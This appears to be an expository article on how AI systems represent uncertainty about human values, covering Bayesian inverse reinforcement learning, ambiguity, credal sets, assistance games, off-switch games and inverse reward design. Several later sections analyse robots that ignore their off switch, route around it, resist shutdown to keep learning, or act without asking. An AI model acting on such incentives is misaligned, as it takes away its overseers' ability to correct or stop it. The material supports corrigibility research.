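# Uncertainty about human values in AI systems: Bayesian priors and the non-probabilistic alternatives

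## Rewards, priors, ambiguity and the rules for choosing

Value learning studies how a machine can infer what people want from their behaviour, so that no programmer has to write the goal down in full. The machine usually infers a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good a person considers it. It starts with many candidate reward functions and uses evidence to tell them apart. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the idea as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, the machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) starts from these principles.

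A machine that is uncertain about human values needs a way to represent that uncertainty and a rule for acting on it. The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and picks the action that is best on average. Other approaches keep a set of candidates, or a set of probability distributions over them, and look for an action that works acceptably well across the whole set. The same evidence can lead to opposite actions under the two kinds of approach.

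The evidence takes many forms. A person can demonstrate a task, pick the better of two robot movements, push a robot arm aside or switch the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person prefers stopping to the path it was about to take. Even a neat row of shoes by the front door is evidence, because somebody took the trouble to line them up. But the machine has to guess what the unlisted options were, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

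A machine that waited until only one candidate reward function remained might never act, and leaving the task undone is also a choice with consequences. Any record of behaviour is finite, and several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well however long the record grows. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states. An expert keeps heading for one state, and its usual move from there leads back to the same state 40 per cent of the time and to each of two others 30 per cent of the time. The expert may value that state or one of the other two, and its behaviour would look the same in each case.

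### From choices to probabilities

Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Write r for a candidate reward function and c for a choice that the machine observes:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) × P(r) / P(c)

P(r) is the prior, the candidate's probability before the machine sees the choice, and P(r | c) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(c) only makes the posteriors add up to one. Most of the modelling goes into P(c | r), the probability that a person with reward function r would make that choice. People slip, so a model in which they always take the best option would break at the first mistake. The usual substitute is the noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) model, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward:

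P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), β = 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and an infinite β describes someone who always picks the best option.

A household robot watches its owner sort old letters in a garage and considers two reward functions. Under the "space" hypothesis, the owner wants to clear floor space, and binning a letter is worth 1 more than keeping it. Under the "keepsake" hypothesis, keeping a letter is worth 1 more. The robot starts at even odds and sees the owner keep a letter. With β = 1, that choice has probability 0.73 under the keepsake hypothesis and 0.27 under the space hypothesis, so the posterior for keepsakes is 0.73. Each further kept letter multiplies the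 odds by e, about 2.7, and after three letters the posterior is 0.95. With β = 3, a single kept letter is enough to raise the posterior to 0.95.

The formula can be derived in several ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives it by assuming that a person perceives the value of each option with random errors that follow a Gumbel distribution. With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It also satisfies Luce's axiom of choice, under which the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Jeon and colleagues instead assume that the value of a person's choices is, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option's value, and that the choices are otherwise as random as this constraint allows. A wider margin then means a lower β.

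None of these derivations makes the model an accurate description of people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the model describes a failure to optimise but does not describe learning, so it needs a further assumption to cover someone who is still finding out what they like. The value of β is also usually a guess. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's choices between answers, and according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice there is to treat β as one fixed number for the overall noise. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful to the inference. In the garage example, a robot that assumes β = 3 when the owner's true β is 1 treats each letter as if it were as much evidence as three.

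For behaviour that runs over many steps, researchers replace the reward of a choice with its Q-value, which is the reward of the present step plus the discounted reward that the person can expect by acting well from then on. This inference takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to solve a planning problem before it can score a candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir sampled candidates by stepping from one reward function to a neighbouring one and revising the plan only when the step made a different plan optimal. Bajgar and colleagues instead keep a distribution over Q-values and compute a reward in one step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best next move from the present Q-value. Theirs is the first Bayesian method to train from raw pixels, and they tested it on tasks that include two Atari games. Most of the inverse reinforcement learning used on roads and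 in navigation apps keeps only a single best-fitting reward function and does not record how uncertain the fit was.

Given a posterior, the Bayesian machine takes the action with the highest expected value. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest average loss over the posterior is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. The spread of the posterior therefore does not affect the choice, and an action worth 10 or −6 at even odds ranks equally with an action worth 2 for certain. Spread does matter when the machine can collect more evidence, or when its designers replace the average with a risk-averse criterion. Bajgar and colleagues use it for both purposes.

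### What a prior can lose

Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, however much evidence supports it. If the robot instead gives the keepsake hypothesis a probability of 0.001, then with β = 1, seven kept letters are enough to raise it above one half.

Designers seldom give a hypothesis zero prior probability on purpose, but they do so in effect whenever they leave one out. The hypotheses a system can consider make up its hypothesis class, and the assumption that this class contains the truth is called realizability. Suppose the owner is putting letters aside for the town archive, and keeps five of ten because those five mention the town. A person watching might work this out, but the robot counts five letters for each of its two hypotheses and ends at even odds, where it began. Nothing in the posterior shows that both hypotheses are wrong.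 This is a case of misspecification, a wrong assumption in the hypothesis class, the prior or the model of human behaviour.

The natural remedy is a long list with the probability spread evenly over it. Ramachandran and Amir suggest this for a designer who is "completely agnostic", using a uniform distribution over the reward of each state between a lower and an upper limit. But a distribution is uniform only relative to some way of describing the quantity. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight that the owner puts on keepsakes as against space. If the designer spreads probability evenly over w, the chance that w exceeds 0.5 is 0.5. If the designer instead spreads it evenly over w squared, which carries the same information, the chance that w exceeds 0.5 is the chance that its square exceeds 0.25, which is 0.75. The probability that keepsakes carry the greater weight has risen from 0.5 to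 0.75, although the machine has learned nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example from climate science, where a model can describe ice by how long it stays in a cloud or by the rate at which it falls out. Each quantity is the inverse of the other, so a flat prior on one is not flat on the other. The entry also includes a Bayesian reply from the philosopher Jon Williamson, that the choice of description encodes some of our evidence. This reply is persuasive where a field has settled on natural units, but much less so where the quantity is the weight of one human value against another.

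A designer also can't avoid assuming a prior by leaving it out of the algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir showed that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully observed, an earlier algorithm with no explicit prior gives the same answer as a Bayesian who picks the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. They preferred to build knowledge of the task into the prior. For example, they expected a task with a goal to have a few high-reward states and many low-reward ones.

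### Ellsberg's urns

A probability of 0.5 for the space hypothesis may rest on ten years of watching the owner or on no evidence. The expected value of each action is the same either way. Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, argued that sensible people choose differently in the two situations and have a reason to do so.

His target was a theorem in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe this as a joint axiomatisation of expected utility and subjective probability. Two of the axioms matter most here. Complete ordering requires a person to rank all the options consistently, either preferring one of any two or finding them equally good.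 The sure-thing principle requires that if two options have the same outcome in some circumstances, the choice between them does not depend on what that outcome is.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the player doesn't know the mix in the other. Most people Ellsberg asked had no preference between the colours within either urn, but preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn whichever colour they were betting on. No probabilities fit those answers, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two must sum to one.

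Another of his urns directly challenges the sure-thing principle. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Within each pair, both bets pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn, and the two pairs differ only in what yellow pays. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers red in the first pair to prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

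Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". He thought it significant that thoughtful people, including Savage when last tested, kept their answers after he had shown them the conflict with the axioms. Later experiments found the pattern in many subjects, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites studies that found it less common than economists had assumed. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, notes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten colours instead of two. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the original answers to a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may well have rigged it. The answers therefore show that preferences many careful people endorse fit no single probability distribution, but they don't prove that a rational agent must avoid the unknown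 urn.

Ellsberg called what the player faces ambiguity, meaning uncertainty for which the evidence supports no single probability. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that cannot be measured. In Ellsberg's account, ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if that information is unreliable or contradictory. Evidence about what people want often has these flaws.

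### Sets of rewards and sets of priors

Ellsberg's player knows that a third of the balls are red and that the share of black balls is between zero and two thirds. The player can represent this state of belief with the set of all probability distributions that meet these conditions, without choosing among them. Such a set is called a credal set. Writers usually assume it is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee on which each member holds one definite opinion. When new evidence arrives, the player updates each distribution by Bayes' rule, and the updated distributions form the new credal set.

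In *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) apply the distinction to machine learning. They call an agent probabilistic if it commits to a single hypothesis, Bayesian if it holds one distribution over hypotheses, and a "Levi agent", after the philosopher Isaac Levi, if it holds a set of such distributions, known as a credal set. They trace interest in credal sets to dissatisfaction with flat priors as models of ignorance.

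Value learning also uses a cruder set without probabilities, the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the evidence so far. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised one such set, all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. The noisily rational model produces a feasible set when β goes to infinity. Each choice then becomes a constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as any alternative, and the set keeps only the reward functions that satisfy it. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must find its way around a rug. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as staying off the rug and reaching the goal, one comparison between two paths cuts the space of possible weights in half.

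A hypothesis is either in a feasible set or out of it, which makes the set simple but brittle. If the owner of the garage bins one letter by accident, a robot that treats choices as constraints permanently rules out the keepsake hypothesis. With a credal set, the same accident only shifts the odds within each prior. Unlike a feasible set, though, a credal set requires some judgement about probability, such as "the space hypothesis has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7". For worst-case reasoning, the feasible set gives the same answer as a credal set that contains every possible prior, because the lowest average always comes from putting all the probability on the worst hypothesis.

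### One decision under several rules

Now the robot must deal with the garage while the owner is away. The bold action is to throw everything out, which is worth 10 if the owner wants the space and −6 if the papers are keepsakes. The cautious action is to box and label the papers, which is worth 1 if the owner wants the space and 2 if the papers are keepsakes. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way. In the table, p is the probability that the owner wants the space. An action's regret is the difference between its value and that of the best action under the same hypothesis.

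| Action | Space | Keepsakes | Worst case | Largest regret | Expected value, p = 0.3 | Expected value, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | −6 | −6 | 8 | −1.2 | 5.2 |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of the bold action is 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6, and that of the cautious action is p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. The bold action has the higher expected value when p exceeds 8/17, about 0.47. At even odds the robot therefore empties the garage, whether those odds come from long acquaintance, from no evidence, or from ten letters that the owner was sorting for the archive. Choosing by expected value satisfies all of Savage's axioms, but the amount of evidence behind a probability cannot affect the choice.

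Maximin picks the action whose worst case is best, and it needs no probabilities. The worst cases are −6, 1 and 0, so the robot boxes the papers. It would do the same if the bold action had a reward of ten million under the space hypothesis, because only each action's worst case counts. Maximin also compares rewards across hypotheses, so its choice depends on where each reward function's zero is set.

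Under minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, the robot goes back to the bold action. If the owner wants the space, boxing the papers forgoes 9 of a possible 10. If the papers are keepsakes, throwing them out costs 8 relative to boxing them. The largest regrets are 8, 9 and 10. Minimax regret is thus a robust rule in the sense that it guards against every hypothesis, and here it leads to the action with the worst possible outcome. (Learning theorists add regret up over time. For N rounds, Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines expected regret as N times the expected reward of the best action, minus the total that the learner can expect to collect.)

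Ellsberg observed that anyone who decides by regret satisfies the sure-thing principle but violates complete ordering. The violation appears in the garage example if we add a fourth action, locking the door for good, worth −10 under the space hypothesis and 4 under the keepsake hypothesis. Its largest regret is 20, so no robot using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available result under the keepsake hypothesis from 2 to 4, which raises the bold action's largest regret from 8 to 10. The cautious action's largest regret stays at 9, so adding an option the robot rejects has reversed its ranking of the bold and cautious actions.

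Neither maximin nor minimax regret, applied to the bare payoffs, accounts for the choices at the urns. Every bet has the same best and worst payoff, and the regrets match too, so a player following either rule would be indifferent. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a version of maximin that does account for the choices. It ranks each action by its lowest expected value across a set of priors. In the three-colour urn, the lowest value is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, while it is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the rule gives the popular answers. Hill explains that the rule keeps a complete ordering but weakens the sure-thing principle.

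Suppose the robot's priors run from p = 0.3 to p = 0.7. The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule scores the bold action at −1.2 and the cautious action at 1.3, so the robot boxes the papers. If the lower end of the range were 0.5, the bold action would score 2 and win. Economists who find worst-case reasoning too pessimistic can take a weighted average of the worst and best cases, a method that goes back to Leonid Hurwicz. With the original range, the bold action wins if the weight on the worst case is below 7/12.

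Truman Bewley in economics and Peter Walley in statistics instead ranked one option above another only when every prior in the set agrees. Under the priors from 0.3 to 0.7, the bold action is better at one end and the cautious action at the other, so neither ranks above the other. Doing nothing is ruled out because the cautious action beats it under every prior. This rule keeps the sure-thing principle but gives up completeness. Hill notes that few people dispute the rankings it gives. The problem is that it leaves some pairs unranked, and for those Hill lists various supplements: fall back on the status quo, defer the decision, choose at random, or apply the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule to the remaining options.

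Levi's test, E-admissibility, admits an option only if it is best under at least one prior in the set. It gives the same result as Walley's test here, since the bold action is best when p is above 8/17 and the cautious action is best when p is below it. The tests give different results if the robot can also do something worth 1.4 under either hypothesis, such as stacking the papers against one wall. Stacking beats the bold action at p = 0.3 and the cautious action at p = 0.7, so neither beats it under every prior and it passes Walley's test. But at every p either the bold or the cautious action is worth at least 1.53, so stacking is never the best choice and fails Levi's test, while the bold and cautious actions still pass both tests.

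Seeing what the owner does with one more letter can settle the choice. With β = 1, if the owner keeps the letter, the range for the space hypothesis falls from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.14–0.46. The whole range is then below 8/17, so the cautious action beats the bold one under every prior. If the owner bins the letter, the range rises to about 0.54–0.86, and the bold action is better under every prior. If the robot had started with every prior from 0 to 1, neither observation would have changed the range, a problem that critics of credal sets have emphasized.

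## The off-switch game and an assistant with a Bayesian prior

So far the garage robot has watched its owner and then acted alone. If the owner is at home, the robot can also ask, and the owner can teach. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled this situation as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. The reward function has a parameter, θ, which stands for what the person wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a prior distribution that both players know (some later versions drop this assumption), and only the person sees its value. At every step, both players see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward.

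The shared payoff solves a problem with copying an inferred reward function. A robot that watched its owner make coffee every morning and adopted the owner's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to maximize the person's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. The shared payoff also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is an explicit goal of the game.

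A person can sometimes teach a robot more about their preferences by doing a task less well. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot with a flat prior that took this as an expert's best work would infer only that staples are worth more, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 in total. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, and the robot infers that the two kinds are worth about the same, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

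There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. The robot therefore needs no other memory of the past, but it has nothing else to rely on if the posterior is wrong.

### Why waiting beats acting

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a robot that is uncertain about its goal has the same reason. In their game the robot has an action in mind whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three possible moves:

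- It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. This yields U if the person lets it go ahead and 0 if the person switches it off.

A rational person lets the action go ahead when U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must then be true of the averages:

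E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

In the garage, the bold action of throwing everything out is worth 10 if the owner wants the space and −6 if the papers are keepsakes. If we ignore the cautious action and the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner wanting the space, the expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6. If the robot waits, the owner will approve the action if they want the space and stop it if the papers are keepsakes, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 2.4 is the expected loss that the owner's veto prevents.

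Waiting is better than acting at once only because the veto depends on U. If lightning stopped the robot 40 per cent of the time, whatever the papers were worth, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 3.6, or 2.16, compared with 3.6 for acting at once.

### People who make mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to owners whom the robot can't fully trust to be rational. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever hypothesis is true. Waiting then yields 10 with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and −6 with probability 0.4 × e, so its expected value is 6 − 8.4e. Acting without waiting has an expected value of 3.6, so waiting is better only if e is below about 0.286. This limit depends heavily on how confident the robot already is.

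| Probability of the space hypothesis | Value of acting | Value of waiting, no errors | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0 | 3.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 6 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 9 | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.006 |

At a prior of 0.375, acting and switching off are equally good, so the robot gains by asking anyone more reliable than a coin toss. At a prior of 0.99, it doesn't gain by asking even an owner who is right 99 times in 100.

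Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern for a noisily rational person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, π′(U) is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's answers follow the value of the action. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the overruling were random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler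 is a poor judge of driving.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested what happens when a designer makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants to secure its deference. In their version of the game, the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

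The robot can also make the mistake, by mishearing the human's answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for a user, Alice. The assistant thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If the assistant mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

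Neth also questions whether a machine would always choose to learn. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a machine can't be certain that it will update correctly. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that hold a credal set instead of a single prior, sometimes refuse free information because it might mislead them.

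This last problem doesn't arise in the off-switch game if the owner is infallible. Waiting is at least as good as the other moves for every value of U, so it is also at least as good under maximin and under every prior in a credal set. Once the owner can err, the rules can recommend different moves. Under maximin, the worst case of waiting is now −6, when the owner wrongly approves, and the worst case of switching off is 0. The robot therefore switches itself off without asking, however rare the owner's mistakes are, which is safe in the garage but makes the robot useless.

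### Fully updated deference

As a Bayesian robot learns about its owner, it becomes more confident, and the error rate it will tolerate falls towards zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, based an objection on this, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring when it has learned all it can.

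Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. People see what it is about to do and try to shut it down. The AI has some reason to comply, since people know the colour. But it does better by resisting, finding out the colour and then making the paperclips. So the AI can stop deferring before it has finished learning, as long as it expects to be able to learn later if it stays switched on.

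*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows how this can happen in an off-switch game that lasts 100 rounds. The robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. If the game had only one round, the robot would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to ignore the order, take no action that round, and propose the other action in the next. The robot becomes obedient again if the person has a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. The robot can then infer from an order to shut down that none of its actions is worth taking.

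Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that asking doesn't inconvenience the owner. In the garage example at 0.99, asking an infallible owner gains only 0.06, so if the inconvenience outweighs that gain, the robot should go ahead without asking. They don't think this is always bad, since an assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless. They also point out that the disobedient robots in their examples usually paused or did something cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the person had just rejected.

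Defenders of assistance games reply that a well-specified robot stops deferring only when it has learned what it needed to know. If the robot's 0.99 is accurate, acting is worth 9.84, while asking an owner who errs 2 per cent of the time is worth about 9.70, so the owner is better off if the robot doesn't ask. In comments published on Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell says that the paperclip example depends on a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours. He adds that if the prior excluded the true reward function but included one that was 0.1 per cent different, people would probably still do far better than they could on their own.

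Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop exploring once it expects that no further evidence is worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He believes that by then, any learning rule people now know how to write down would have ended up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether the AI can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

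Russell's reply is right about a robot whose prior and model of the person are sound. But people want an off switch mainly in case the prior or the model is wrong, and his reply doesn't cover that case.

### Carey's faulty robots

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a series of small games in which a programmer has made a mistake. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. At each step the person recommends a move, which the robot treats as evidence about θ before deciding for itself.

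In one case out of ten, someone has typed a plus sign for a minus in the robot's formula, so the robot values the risky path at 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ. The faulty formula gives either 2 or 54, and the robot rates the risky path above the safe one for both values of θ. A recommendation can only give the robot information about θ, so nothing the person recommends can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which makes the true reward −50 and contributes −2.5 to the person's expected reward. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining cases contribute at most 1.9 and the person expects a loss whatever they do.

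Carey then put an off switch on the risky path. The faulty robot ignores it, because shutting down is worth 0 and carrying on seems to be worth 2 or 54. In general, a robot of this kind ignores a shutdown instruction if, after treating the instruction as evidence, it still expects more from carrying on. Carey tried several repairs:

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does when told to shut down | Best result the person can expect |
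|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Carries on | A loss |
| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but there is a path around the switch | Takes the path around | A loss |
| It gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and the path around costs a little | Shuts down | A gain |
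| Shutting down pays as much as carrying on, and the path around pays a little | Takes the path around | A loss |

All these games violate the off-switch theorem's assumption that the robot's posterior over θ is correct. If the reward formula is wrong, the posterior won't converge on the truth, however much evidence the robot collects. The repairs fail for other reasons. Forcing the robot to obey works only while the robot can't avoid the part of the game that contains the switch. Utility indifference gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on, and its success here depends on whether avoiding that part of the game slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward. Carey expects that a real system might well find a use for the hardware of its own off switch, in which case avoiding the switch would raise its reward.

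In another of Carey's examples, the robot has a faulty model of what people do. Some researchers had proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicts the person's choices, and act on its own only if the predictions are good. Carey's robot can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same label. The person always chooses the better action, so the robot predicts the label correctly every time and passes the check. From then on it always performs the worse action, so if the better action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

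A hypothesis missing from the prior has the same effect in the garage example. Suppose the papers are keepsakes, but the designer never thought of keepsakes, so the space hypothesis has a prior of 1. However many times the owner shouts "stop", the keepsake hypothesis stays at zero. A robot that assumes owners are wrong 10 per cent of the time therefore concludes that each shout is a mistake and still expects 10 from emptying the garage. If the keepsake hypothesis had started at 0.001, each shout would have multiplied its odds by 9, and the robot would have stopped after four shouts (assuming that the owner's errors are independent).

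Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on an error-free prior, reward function and list of actions. He recommends a small, separate module that detects shutdown commands and can override everything else. It should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the robot should have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game, but his own attempts with utility indifference did not solve the incentive problem. In a personal note on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave writes that, as far as he knows, the creators of assistance games never believed that their framework solved the cases Carey describes.

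### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

A robot with a correct prior and a perfectly rational owner can still have a reason to bypass the off switch. In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each player see only part of the situation.

In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

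| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of 2 and agrees, so the expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any question is about modern code, and agrees only if they have version 2.0. Legacy code yields 3 with version 1.0 and −1 with version 2.0, and modern code yields 0 and 5, for an average of 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well, so the best possible assistant acts without asking half the time.

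Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without lowering the expected payoff if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows. If instead the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, the assistant can defer less to a better-informed person. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks a user who can see only the first digit, and the expected payoff is 1. If the user can see the whole number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. The extra information lets the pair avoid the single worst combination and run the code in every other case, which requires the assistant to ask less often.

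Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can change it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

These results assume a single round, a rational person, and that asking a question doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples occur in practice. Within the model, the person gains whenever the assistant skips the question, because the payoff is the person's own. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. An assistant that bypasses the off switch to maximise the payoff could then do something the person would have wanted to stop.

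## Inverse reward design and cautious planning on a posterior

Carey's faulty robot took a mistyped reward function as the definition of what its owner wanted, so nothing the owner recommended could correct it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should instead treat the reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. A designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there, so it is good evidence about those situations but poor evidence about any others.

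In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to walk to a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She thinks only of grass and paths, so her formula contains no penalty for lava. A robot that follows the formula exactly will cross lava whenever that is the shortest route.

### From a written reward to a posterior

The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Write v for the weights in Alice's formula, w for a candidate set of weights that she might truly want, and φ(v) for the average feature counts of a robot that follows v in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that Alice is more likely to write a formula the better the resulting behaviour is by her true weights:

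P(v | w) = exp(β × w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here w·φ(v) is the true value of the behaviour that v produces, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every formula she could have written. This is the noisily rational model again, with formulas as the options. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Suppose Alice tests the robot on a map with two routes. The direct route crosses four cells of grass, and the detour stays on dirt but takes two extra steps. She can write a formula that penalises grass, which sends the robot on the detour, or one that ignores grass, which sends it on the direct route. If her true reward is −1 for each grass cell and each extra step, the detour is worth −2 and the direct route −4. With β = 1, she then writes the grass penalty with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.88. If she minds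 only the extra steps, the direct route is worth 0 and the probability falls to 0.12. A robot that starts at even odds between these two hypotheses and reads a formula with a grass penalty therefore assigns probability 0.88 to the hypothesis that she minds the grass.

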